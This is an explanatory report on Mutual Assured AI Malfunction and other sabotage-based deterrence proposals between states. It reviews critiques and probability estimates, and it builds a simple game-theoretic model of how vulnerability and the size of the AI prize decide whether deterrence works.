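# Sabotage-based deterrence of AI projects and the size of the AI prize

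## What is sabotage-based deterrence of AI projects?

Sabotage-based deterrence of AI projects is a proposed way for states to restrain one another's AI development. Each state warns its rivals that it will disrupt, and if necessary destroy, any AI project that looks likely to give its owner lasting dominance over everyone else. If the threat works, no state starts such a project. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

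The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which only matches humans at most of them. MAIM is one of three parts of the paper's strategy. The other two are nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI and the chips that run it away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and competitiveness, which includes domestic chip manufacturing and the military use of AI.

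### Deterrence and preventive attack

To deter someone is to discourage them from doing something by changing what they expect to happen if they do it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, uses Taiwan as an example. The United States hints that a Chinese invasion would bring American military intervention and severe economic consequences, and hopes that Beijing will decide the island is not worth taking.

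In 1960 the political scientist Glenn Snyder divided deterrence into two kinds, a division strategists still use. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so heavily that an invader expects to be beaten back. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded, as when governments promise economic sanctions against any country that attacks its neighbour. Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, a survey for the Australian navy's research centre, found that leading theorists regard denial as the more reliable of the two. Lawrence Freedman's reason is that a state gains control of the situation if it has to carry out a threat of denial, but must go on coercing if it has to carry out a punishment. Michael Mazarr, whom Rushby also discusses, argues that denial works by taking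 away the would-be aggressor's confidence that it can reach its objectives.

Sabotage of an AI project is mostly a form of denial, since it attacks what the project was supposed to produce. It is an unusual form because the saboteur has to break something in a rival's territory or computers when the rival has attacked nobody, whereas a state defending its border blocks an invader.

Strategists call this a preventive attack, meaning one made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. The standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. A preemptive attack is made when the rival is about to strike, as when Israel attacked Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai in 1967. Writers on MAIM use both words. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a summary of the paper for general readers, uses the phrase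 "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks often writes of preemption, arguing that a rival close to superintelligence is already an imminent threat. By the stricter definitions, most of what MAIM involves is prevention.

### An earlier proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, also cited Osirak as a precedent when he defended his call to use force against AI projects, the best-known earlier one. In an essay that TIME published on 29 March 2023, he asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI models. Governments would shut down the big clusters of specialised chips, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

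Yudkowsky added in notes over the next two days that he had conventional weapons in mind and wanted to keep the taboo on the first use of nuclear weapons. But he thought the signatories should be ready to strike even a nuclear-armed country that threatened to retaliate. He also wanted them to announce well in advance what they would fight over, because he believed a lack of clarity about this had started both world wars. He thought this clarity was needed even if the danger wasn't real, because the allied governments would act if they believed a rival's cluster might kill their populations, and the rival needed to know that.

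His reason was loss of control, meaning an advanced AI acting against its builders' wishes with no one able to stop it. He expected a superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone, including its owners, so he wanted governments to stop treating AI as a contest between nations. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang kept the threat against data centres but made it part of that contest. In their scheme, each great power threatens the others to protect itself, so no coalition has to enforce a common rule. Each power fears a rival's superintelligence even if it obeys its builders, as well as one that doesn't.

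### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

The reasoning behind MAIM runs in five steps:

1. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control of it.
2. If it keeps control, it can overpower its rivals.
3. If it loses control, the AI endangers every state, the builder's rivals among them.
4. Either way, rivals have strong reason to disable the project before it is finished, and they have the means.
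5. Any state able to build superintelligence can foresee this, so it will expect to fail and will not try.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explained the second step in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argued that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could quickly design new weapons, including better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. They put less weight on any single weapon than on the state's ability to develop and field breakthroughs faster than anyone else. That state might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Such a position is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, can effectively resist. They also argued that promises would not reassure rivals, and that Russia, for example, would take no comfort if the United States promised to use its superintelligence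 only for peaceful ends.

For the third step, they pointed to what they call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it the most plausible route to dominance and also a plausible route to losing control, since the AIs would have broad freedom to act and humans would oversee little of the work. Even the builder's allies would have cause for alarm, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten them too.

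A government watching a rival's AI project does not need to predict whether the engineers will be able to control what they are building, because both outcomes are bad for it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed published in the week of the paper's release to present its case to a wide readership, gave an example. If Beijing were ahead of the American laboratories and close to a superintelligence able to improve itself, Washington would face a grave threat whether or not Beijing could control it, and might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. If the Americans were ahead, Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could be expected to do the same. The op-ed gave Russia little chance of building superintelligence first, but a state can take part in MAIM as a saboteur without being a serious contender in the race.

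Hendrycks and Khoja hold that today's leading AI projects are exposed to attack because they need enormous data centres, have lax security, and rely on chips whose supply is easy to interrupt. How much sabotage could achieve is disputed, but the fifth step requires only that the builder expects it to work. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter a bid for dominance, which is an AI project that rivals believe could give its owner lasting power over them. Because this definition depends on what rivals believe, a government might provoke sabotage by starting a large project even if its aims are modest.

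### What sets off the response, and how it escalates

MAIM threatens only AI work that crosses some threshold, or red line. Hendrycks's favoured example is the intelligence recursion. In a post that MIRI quoted, he described it as thousands of AIs carrying out fully automated AI research, and he expected such an effort to take months and to be visible from outside. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists some capabilities as critical, including highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology.

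Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threshold can stay somewhat imprecise, though "AGI" would be too vague because no rival could tell when it had crossed that line. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed eager to test the limit. Governments could start with a rough line and sharpen it through talks. If talks failed, the other side would learn from a first act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

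Once a state decides to act, it has a ladder of responses:

- Espionage comes first, to learn how far the rival's project has got. Hendrycks and Khoja regard this as ordinary business for intelligence agencies, which spy on rivals' technology even when much less is at issue.
- Covert sabotage damages or slows the project while the saboteur stays hidden.
- An open cyberattack does similar harm without concealment, and so also works as a warning.
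- Physical strikes destroy data centres or other equipment.
- Wider hostilities, at the top, threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

MIRI's analysis gives two reasons for escalating in steps. Gradual escalation gives the other side repeated chances to back down, and it lets an attacker who does not know in advance which measures will be enough try the milder ones first. The analysis also notes that, near the top of the escalation ladder, the measures shift from denying a rival its AI, for example by wrecking a data centre, to punishing the rival for having it by attacking unrelated assets, which leaves the AI intact.

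Hendrycks and Khoja think the escalation ladder would still be worth having if a government kept racing despite the threats. That government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might turn to less dangerous methods if the worst threats were tied to the most dangerous ones. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

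### Keeping the regime steady

Threats of sabotage could easily escalate into war, so Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several precautions. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear beforehand, so that a government that suffers a limited attack can recognise it as limited. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a larger conflict, and to open their AI projects to inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, both of which could in time supplement spying. The threat of sabotage is also supposed to encourage states to accept inspection, since a state that fears attack has a reason to let inspectors in and show that it is doing nothing alarming.

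The last measure is restraint in hardening AI projects, which means protecting them by burying, dispersing, duplicating or defending them. Under the regime, each side tolerates the other's AI programme because it could stop that programme if it had to. A state that begins to bury its data centres is taking that assurance away, and its rivals may decide to strike while they still can. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, instead recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and they too present their strategy as a way to deter conflict.

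### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name MAIM is a play on MAD, mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. This ability to retaliate is called a secure second strike, and it means neither side can win by shooting first. It usually relies on missiles carried by submarines, because an attacker cannot count on finding them all. The TIME op-ed predicted that the pursuit of an AI monopoly would give way to mutual deterrence, much as the American nuclear monopoly gave way after roughly four years to a balance that was tense but held.

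The parallel is looser than the names suggest, and Hendrycks and Khoja have since called it pedagogical. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it has to act while its rival is still building superintelligence, because once the rival has finished, the state might no longer be able to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which were meant to interrupt the work rather than to retaliate.

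In their view, MAIM therefore doesn't have two of the requirements of nuclear deterrence. It doesn't need a guaranteed ability to hit back after an attack, because the saboteur moves first. It also doesn't need attribution, which means tracing an attack to its author. A nuclear power needs attribution to know whom to retaliate against, but a government deciding whether to start an AI project needs to know only that somebody will probably wreck it.

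MAIM also has a different standard of success from MAD. MAD would have failed the first time the two sides used their arsenals on each other. Some sabotage may take place under MAIM, and its defenders would still count the regime a success if the result was a slower and more cautious race. They do not expect it to last as long as MAD has, but hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to arrangements that each can verify.

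### A forecast and a recommendation

"MAIM" can refer to a prediction or a policy, and the two are easily confused. The prediction is that states will threaten and sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects, whether or not anyone advises them to. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default regime in this sense. The policy is that states should accept this situation, preserve it and make it safer. The op-ed moves from one to the other within a few lines. It expects MAIM to become the default, then says that the United States "must make clear" that it will answer destabilising projects, and should expand its surveillance and its capacity for cyberattack so that it can. An endorsement that the Center for AI Safety published alongside the strategy treats MAIM only as a policy and urges policymakers to put it into action.

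Hendrycks and Khoja later distinguished their "core observations" about how states will behave from their proposals for what states should do about it. They used this distinction to answer the objection that poor intelligence could lead to a mistaken attack. That danger, they argued, comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist with or without MAIM. They intended their proposals to make otherwise unplanned preemption more orderly. When Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this describes the bid for dominance, and that threatening to sabotage such a bid is self-defence.

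Either claim could be true without the other. States might repeatedly sabotage one another's projects without ever settling into a stable regime, which would make the forecast right and the policy hopeless. Or a regime of mutual restraint might be well worth having, but governments might do nothing to create it because they aren't convinced that superintelligence is coming.

The forecast depends on vulnerability, which gives states the opportunity for sabotage, and on the stakes, which give them the motive. Vulnerability is how likely sabotage is to stop an AI project or set it back by a long time. The stakes are everything a state could gain or lose from the outcome, including the harm from an AI nobody controls, the loss if a rival won, and the prize, which is what a state expects to gain by being first to very advanced AI. Since governments act on what they believe, as Yudkowsky pointed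 out in 2023, the perceived prize may matter more than the real one. Both would be smaller if the winner's lead were contestable, meaning that rivals could erode it by catching up, copying, stealing or countering. Writers on MAIM disagree about whether the argument depends more on vulnerability or on the stakes.

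## Do the proposals rest on vulnerability or on the stakes?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang derive MAIM in two ways. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from vulnerability. It cites the "relative ease" of sabotaging a destabilising AI project, by covert cyberattack or by strikes on data centres, and concludes that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It mentions a motive for sabotage only in the word "destabilising", which implies that rivals will have something to fear.

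A longer passage in the paper starts with the stakes for rivals, who face "a direct threat" to their survival whether or not the builder keeps control of its AI. It then lists the means of sabotage. Its conclusion is also more cautious, saying that the great powers are "approaching" a situation like MAD and that the regime is "potentially stable" if states maintain it carefully.

Hendrycks and Khoja follow the order of the longer passage. They first argue at length for what they call their "main premise", that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. They later cite exposed data centres and lax security as the reason states can act on that incentive. This order shows that MAIM's defenders don't think ease of sabotage is enough, though it doesn't settle which part matters more to the argument.

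### Why the argument needs both

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis of MAIM, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Two of them concern credibility. The state making a threat must have the capability to carry it out and the will to do so despite the harm to itself. AI projects' vulnerability to sabotage provides the capability. The will depends on the stakes, because a government will risk a war only to avoid something it considers worse.

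AI projects in 2025 come close to an example of vulnerable targets that no state had the will to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja regarded them as highly vulnerable, yet Abecassis asked in April of that year why no state seemed to be threatening or sabotaging them to stop AI progress, export controls aside. He left the question open. If the projects were as exposed as MAIM's defenders believe, the simplest answer is that no government yet feared a rival's AI enough to attack. But fear of retaliation would also explain the lack of attacks, and covert sabotage might have left no public trace.

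High stakes look more dangerous when AI projects are not vulnerable to sabotage, because a frightened government that cannot sabotage its rivals has no reason to become more restrained. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

A state's willingness to sabotage a rival's AI project also depends on the consequences it would face. Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers linked to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders considering sabotage would have to weigh American domination against nuclear war, and they might prefer to risk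 domination.

Vulnerability and will are hard to separate, because the attacks open to a state depend on how much it is prepared to risk. Delaney's own later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks China's options by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks, followed by hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers and launching conventional missile strikes. The most severe is using nuclear weapons, including detonations high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the continental United States. He expects the strength of China's convictions to determine how far it would go. American data centres that are fairly safe from a worried China could therefore be badly exposed if it became desperate.

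States need little motive, however, for sabotage that is easy to carry out. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that cyber commands prepare to disrupt it just as readily. A reader who commented on the Substack version of Delaney's essay argued similarly that China's habit of seeking strategic parity would probably be enough to make it weaken or steal from American AI projects, even if it did not believe that the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If MAIM could rest on vulnerability alone, this would be why. But the sabotage that states carry out routinely is likely to be mild and only slow a project down, whereas MAIM requires the builder to expect the project to fail.

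### The gap between rivals

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that superintelligence would bring domination, partly because the American lead over China, about six months when they wrote, might never become large. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment under their essay that this did not contradict the paper. The defender argued that the gap between a state's AI and its rival's endangers the state, whatever level either has reached. If both sides could be highly confident that the gap would stay small throughout, each would have less incentive to attack.

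This is a large concession because it makes the motive for sabotage depend on how the race goes. Two countries that reached superintelligence together would have much less to fear from each other than one country would if its rival got there alone.

The defender added that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability if progress speeds up. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that rate, a country six months behind would be missing about five years of progress at the old pace. This is why the defender counts an attempt at an intelligence recursion as a bid for dominance, while other kinds of AI development might not be one. A government therefore cares less about today's gap than about the gap it expects, and if it thinks a recursion is near, having kept up so far will not reassure it much.

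The comment mentions another motive, a high perceived risk that the rival will lose control of its AI. A small gap does not weaken this motive, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten a country a month behind as much as one ten years behind.

The defender also suggested that stealing a rival's model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI, is arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap. This stretches the idea of sabotage, because the theft reduces the fear of domination but leaves the rival's project running. The theft also gives a second government the same AI, which does not make loss of control less likely.

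The forecast in MAIM relies on the stakes to explain why states would attack, while almost all of the defender's policy proposals aim to keep attack possible. The defender argues that states should keep AI projects vulnerable even if technology makes them easier to protect. States might agree to accept inspection, leave their data centres unhardened, and keep their computing power in a few large centres even when they no longer need to. A state could also threaten to attack any large underground data centre that a rival tried to build. Governments can regulate how vulnerable projects are, but they have less control over how much power superintelligence would give its owner.

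### Delaney's three premises

Delaney restates the forecast as three premises, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur. Each assumes that the ones before it hold:

- **Fear:** China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. He gives this 70%.
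- **Attack:** China will act to prevent it, and its attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. He gives this 60%.
- **Retreat:** The United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this 60% as well.

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%.

The fear premise is the claim about the prize, seen from the losing side. Delaney says that no particular date or threshold makes the difference and that "the gap in capabilities is what counts". The defender who commented on his earlier essay holds the same position. Vulnerability is not a separate premise, but the attack and retreat premises both depend on it. The sabotage has to delay the Americans by six months, and if the attacks were weak, the United States might carry on in hardened or dispersed facilities.

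Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring much less power, and that China will see this, might lower fear to 30%. The table shows the result of this change and, for comparison, two others.

| Case | Fear | Attack | Retreat | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Much smaller perceived prize | 30% | 60% | 60% | 11% |
| Certainty about the prize | 100% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
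| Much weaker or rarer attacks | 70% | 26% | 60% | 11% |

If the other figures stay fixed, the forecast falls in proportion to belief in the prize. This does not make the prize more important than vulnerability, because the forecast is the product of all the premises, and cutting the figure for attack to 26% would lower it just as much. Doubt about the prize is also not the main reason Delaney's forecast is low. Even if he were certain that China would fear disempowerment, his forecast would be only 36%.

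The other figures would probably change too. Delaney treats the premises as "largely independent", but he also says China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce American response. Doubts about the prize could easily affect the other premises in the same way. A Chinese government that was only just persuaded of the danger would take fewer risks. If the chance of attack fell to 40% as a result, the total would drop from 11% to about 7%. But an American government that expected less from winning might give up more readily. If the chance of retreat rose to 80% instead, the total would be about 14%. The calculation can't show which effect is larger.

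It also leaves out sabotage by a China that does not fear disempowerment. If, for illustration, there were a 10% chance of an equally effective regime in that case, adding it to Delaney's figures would give about 28% if the chance of fear is 70%, and about 18% if it is 30%. The forecast still falls, but less steeply. Fear might also be hard to lower that far, since Delaney argues for it partly by citing the danger that the Americans lose control of their AI, and someone who expects a smaller prize may be just as worried about that.

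Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. But by his own definition, that delay has already happened once the attack premise holds, whether or not the United States then backs down. The chance of such a delay should therefore be at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the 25% is better read as the chance of the whole sequence, ending in an American retreat. The 25% also excludes cases where the threat alone keeps the United States from racing, because no attack would take place and the attack premise would be false. Delaney does allow for this possibility in his text, where he says that the best American strategy might be not to race, or not to race visibly.

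Two readers of the Substack version, both of whom follow the subject closely, disagreed widely about fear, the first step in the argument. One gave it a 90% probability, expecting the Chinese government to take AI seriously once it could help people hack computers or make biological weapons. This reader also estimated the other premises and arrived at about 60% for a regime of mild sabotage and about 17% for one with extreme attacks, but warned that the premises were highly correlated in practice. The other reader was much more sceptical than Delaney and doubted that senior party officials would find such a threat believable enough to risk a war over. Two comments are little evidence of what Beijing will think.

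### Making sabotage easier on purpose

Some proposals put more weight on vulnerability. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda by two of Abecassis's colleagues, describe a regime they call Threat of Sabotage. As in MAIM, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. Barnett and Scher are unsure whether it would be stable, and say that this depends on three things:

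- visibility, or how well each country can see the others' progress;
- the capability to sabotage;
- breakout time, or how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI.

Rivals have to be able to detect a violation and respond within the breakout time. If detection took two months and effective sabotage took another two, a three-month breakout time would be too short.

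States could deliberately improve all three. For visibility, Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries allowed reconnaissance flights over their own territory. For breakout time, they suggest dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. If AIs that could automate AI research already existed, states might have to delete them, and Barnett and Scher admit that verifying this looks difficult. They also ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. AI projects would need security that keeps out terrorists but still lets rival governments in.

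Abecassis would instead draw the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips, or at the concentration of large amounts of computing power in data centres. He thinks waiting for fully automated AI research would leave action until the last possible moment, because a permitted use of AI, such as autonomous programming, could turn into a decisive strategic advantage too quickly for rivals to notice and respond. Factories and large data centres are easier to watch than a model's abilities, and stopping a rival there would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits.

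Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion proved too fast to serve as a red line, better inspection would help states commit to earlier ones. Abecassis thinks MAIM's way of obtaining that inspection is circular, because states are supposed to win it by threatening sabotage but can't tell when to carry out the threat until they have it. An earlier red line avoids part of this problem, since governments can already see large construction projects from outside.

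Even with these changes, deterrence would still depend on leaders being willing to act. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether world leaders would carry out aggressive sabotage. They observe that destroying data centres would be a drastic step in relations between the United States and China, and that past sabotage has mostly taken place in wartime. Enforcing an earlier red line may require more resolve, because a government would have to threaten a chip factory or data centre with many ordinary uses, years before anyone could show that it was leading to superintelligence. The government would also have to accept the same limits at home. Leaders who were unsure about the danger might reasonably refuse, even if the target were easy to hit.

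These proposals rest on somewhat different stakes from MAIM, however. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis all work at an institute whose main fear is loss of control, and a government that shared this fear could have reason to enforce an early line even if it expected no country to win lasting mastery. Their proposals could therefore hold up better than MAIM if the prize were small. But governments would still need to believe in the danger of uncontrolled AI early enough to make sacrifices to avoid it. Barnett and Scher warn that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. The main geopolitical motive for sabotage would then be weaker, but both countries would still have an economic motive to build.

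## How does the size of the prize change the deterrence calculation?

A bigger prize makes a rival more willing to sabotage an AI project, but it also makes the project's owner more willing to go ahead despite the threat. For deterrence to work, the prize has to be large enough to alarm the rival and small enough for the owner to give up. The simple model below, made for this report as an illustration, shows when both are possible. Its numbers are round figures in arbitrary units, not estimates.

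### One bid and one saboteur

The model has two states, a leader in AI and a rival. The leader decides whether to make a bid for dominance, which costs it C. If nobody interferes, the bid succeeds with probability q. If it succeeds, the leader wins a prize worth S and the rival loses the same amount.

The rival sees the bid and decides whether to sabotage it. Sabotage stops the bid with probability p, the model's measure of vulnerability. If the rival sabotages the bid, it loses K, perhaps through retaliation or diplomatic damage, and the leader loses E on top of C, for example in wrecked equipment. If the leader does not bid, both sides get zero. The model leaves out the chance that the AI escapes control, which would give the rival another reason to attack.

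The rival chooses last, so its decision is the place to start. If it does nothing, it expects to lose qS. If it sabotages the bid, the leader wins only when the sabotage fails, so the rival's expected loss falls to (1−p)qS, but it also pays K. Sabotage is worthwhile if

pqS > K, or S > K/(pq).

The leader can foresee this. If it expects sabotage, a bid brings in (1−p)qS on average and costs C + E, so the threat deters it if

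(1−p)qS < C + E, or S < (C+E)/((1−p)q).

Deterrence needs both conditions to hold:

K/(pq) < S < (C+E)/((1−p)q).

The left-hand figure is the sabotage threshold, the prize above which the rival would attack. The right-hand figure is the defiance threshold, the prize above which the leader would bid anyway.

Suppose q = 0.5, K = 10, C = 2, E = 8 and p = 0.8. The sabotage threshold is 10/(0.8 × 0.5) = 25, and the defiance threshold is 10/(0.2 × 0.5) = 100. An unopposed bid is worth making once S exceeds C/q, which is 4.

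| Prize (S) | Rival's response to a bid | Leader's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Tolerates it | Holds back | The prize is not worth the cost |
| 4 to 25 | Tolerates it | Bids | The bid goes ahead unopposed |
| 25 to 100 | Sabotages it | Holds back | Deterrence |
| Above 100 | Sabotages it | Bids | The bid and the sabotage both happen |

With a prize of 50, for example, the rival would lose 25 on average by doing nothing and 15 by attacking, so its threat to attack is believable. The leader would expect to gain 5 from a bid that costs it 10, so it holds back. With a prize of 200, the leader would expect to gain 20 for the same cost, so it bids. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe something like this last case in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they give extreme escalation as the typical outcome of a "Superintelligence Manhattan Project", a national crash programme.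 In Barnett and Scher's version of the regime, countries might police themselves to avoid provoking anyone, or they might carry out escalating sabotage.

The rival is better off with a prize of 30 than with a prize of 20. At 20, its threat isn't credible, so the leader bids and the rival loses 10 on average. At 30, the threat is credible, so the leader doesn't bid and the rival loses nothing. A government that hopes to deter a bid therefore has a reason to exaggerate its alarm, and the leader has a reason to discount what that government says.

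### What vulnerability decides and what the prize decides

If p falls to 0.4, the sabotage threshold rises to 50 and the defiance threshold falls to about 33. Deterrence requires a prize above the first threshold and below the second, so it is impossible here. The leader bids unopposed for any prize between 4 and 50, and bids despite sabotage for any prize above 50.

The sabotage threshold lies below the defiance threshold only if

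p > K/(K + C + E),

which is 0.5 with these numbers. S does not appear in this condition, and neither does q. Vulnerability, together with the costs of a fight, decides whether any prize could produce deterrence. The size of the prize then decides whether deterrence happens in a particular case. More vulnerability mainly helps with large prizes. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the sabotage threshold barely moves, from 25 to 22, but the defiance threshold doubles to 200, because the leader's chance of surviving the sabotage has halved.

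The same formulas can be read the other way round, with the prize fixed and vulnerability varying:

| Prize (S) | Bid goes ahead unopposed | Bid and sabotage both happen | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | p below 0.67 | Never | p above 0.67 |
| 60 | p below 0.33 | p from 0.33 to 0.67 | p above 0.67 |
| 100 | p below 0.2 | p from 0.2 to 0.8 | p above 0.8 |
| 1,000 | p below 0.02 | p from 0.02 to 0.98 | p above 0.98 |

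Fights occur over projects of middling vulnerability, which are exposed enough to tempt the rival to attack but safe enough for the leader to hope they will survive. This middle range doesn't exist when the prize is below 40, and it covers almost all levels of vulnerability when the prize is very large.

This helps explain how MAIM's defenders and Frelinger and Mueller can recommend opposite policies for the same purpose. Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of the race to the expectation that the first mover will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want AI projects to be resilient, which lowers p, whereas MAIM keeps p high. With a prize of 60, either policy could avoid a fight if a state carried it far enough, but partial hardening might be worse than none.

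### When the two sides see different prizes

The two governments may value the outcome differently. The sabotage threshold depends on how much the rival fears losing, and the defiance threshold depends on how much the leader hopes to gain. When p is 0.8, deterrence works only if the rival fears losing more than 25 and the leader hopes to gain less than 100.

Deterrence is easier when the rival fears a large loss and the leader hopes for only a small gain. It can work even at p = 0.4 if the rival fears a loss of 60 and the leader hopes to gain 20. Sabotage would then reduce the rival's expected loss by 0.4 × 0.5 × 60 = 12, which is more than the 10 it costs. The leader would expect to gain 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6 from its bid, which is less than the 10 the bid costs. In setting out the reasoning behind MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar contest, in which China would rather risk war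 than be dominated by the United States, and the United States would rather concede some AI development than fight China.

An ambitious leader and a complacent rival have the opposite effect. If the leader hopes for 60 and the rival fears a loss of only 20, the bid goes ahead unopposed even at p = 0.8.

The leader also has to guess what the rival fears. Suppose p is 0.8, the leader hopes for 50, and the rival fears a loss of 40, but the leader thinks the rival fears a loss of only 20. The leader bids, expecting no interference, but the rival attacks, and the leader ends up 5 worse off on average than if it had done nothing. It would have held back if it had known what the rival believed. Delaney's 70% estimate for Chinese fear of disempowerment covers only one of the beliefs that matter here, because Beijing's fear would not restrain an American government that failed to notice it.

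### Does the threat outweigh the gains?

The checklist that David Abecassis wrote for MIRI has seven conditions, and most of them have a counterpart in the model.

| Condition for successful deterrence | Counterpart in the model |
|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Every bid is recognisable as a bid |
| The deterring state can monitor the red line | The rival sees the bid in time |
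| It can communicate the red line clearly | The leader knows what the rival counts as a bid |
| Its capability is credible | p is high |
| Its will is credible | pqS > K |
| The threat outweighs the potential net gains | (1−p)qS < C + E |
| The other side responds to costs and benefits | The leader compares them before it bids |

Abecassis doubts that MAIM can meet the sixth condition, which he calls potency. If the winner gains lasting dominance and the loser faces subjugation or destruction, governments will want superintelligence very badly. He expects sabotage to delay an AI project without guaranteeing its failure, and he thinks delay is too weak a threat to deter a state with so much to win. In the model's terms, he argues that S exceeds the defiance threshold, partly because S is huge and partly because p is low.

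Whether delay is enough to deter the leader depends on how far ahead it is. If it leads by six months and an attack sets it back by a year, the rival may finish first, and the leader's bid loses most of its expected value. If it leads by three years, the same attack removes much less. A delay that removes 80% of a bid's expected value deters the leader as much as sabotage that stops 80% of bids outright. Abecassis's objection is therefore weaker when rivals are close behind, but stronger if the two sides sabotage each other, since equal delays leave the lead unchanged.

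He expects states to make up for weak sabotage by threatening wider punishment, which raises E. A fixed punishment cannot deter a leader if the prize is large enough. But a rival that fears losing more may well be prepared to do more damage, so E could grow with the prize. Suppose that E is a fraction e of S. The leader then holds back if

(1−p)qS < C + eS,

which is true for every S once e reaches (1−p)q. That fraction is 0.1 at p = 0.8 and 0.3 at p = 0.4. If punishment keeps pace with the prize in this way, there is no defiance threshold at all.

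But harsher attacks also hurt the attacker more. If K grows as a fraction k of S, the rival will attack only if k is below pq, which is 0.4 at p = 0.8 and 0.2 at p = 0.4. With weak sabotage, the punishment has to hurt the leader at least one and a half times as much as it hurts the state that inflicts it. Two nuclear powers that can retaliate in kind would find that ratio hard to achieve. Punishment is also limited because a rival can do nothing worse to a state than destroy it. A government that expects subjugation if it loses the race may think it has little more to fear. Abecassis worries that relying on punishment would bring much higher risks of uncontrolled escalation.

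In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe one way that states could be pushed towards harsher threats. AI-assisted monitoring might make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If projects also resisted other forms of sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Suppose missiles stop a bid as reliably as covert sabotage did, with p still at 0.8, but K rises to 40 and E to 58. The thresholds move to 100 and 600. The threat of covert sabotage deterred bids for prizes between 25 and 100, but those prizes now attract unopposed bids. If deterrence fails, the attack costs the two sides a combined 98 instead of 18.

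Abecassis also points out, in MAIM's favour, that governments are often risk-averse and might refuse a gamble that looks worthwhile on average. At p = 0.8, a leader that expects sabotage has only a 10% chance of success. If it values that chance at half its average value, the defiance threshold rises from 100 to 200. However, he adds that fear, ambition or domestic politics could make leaders more willing to gamble.

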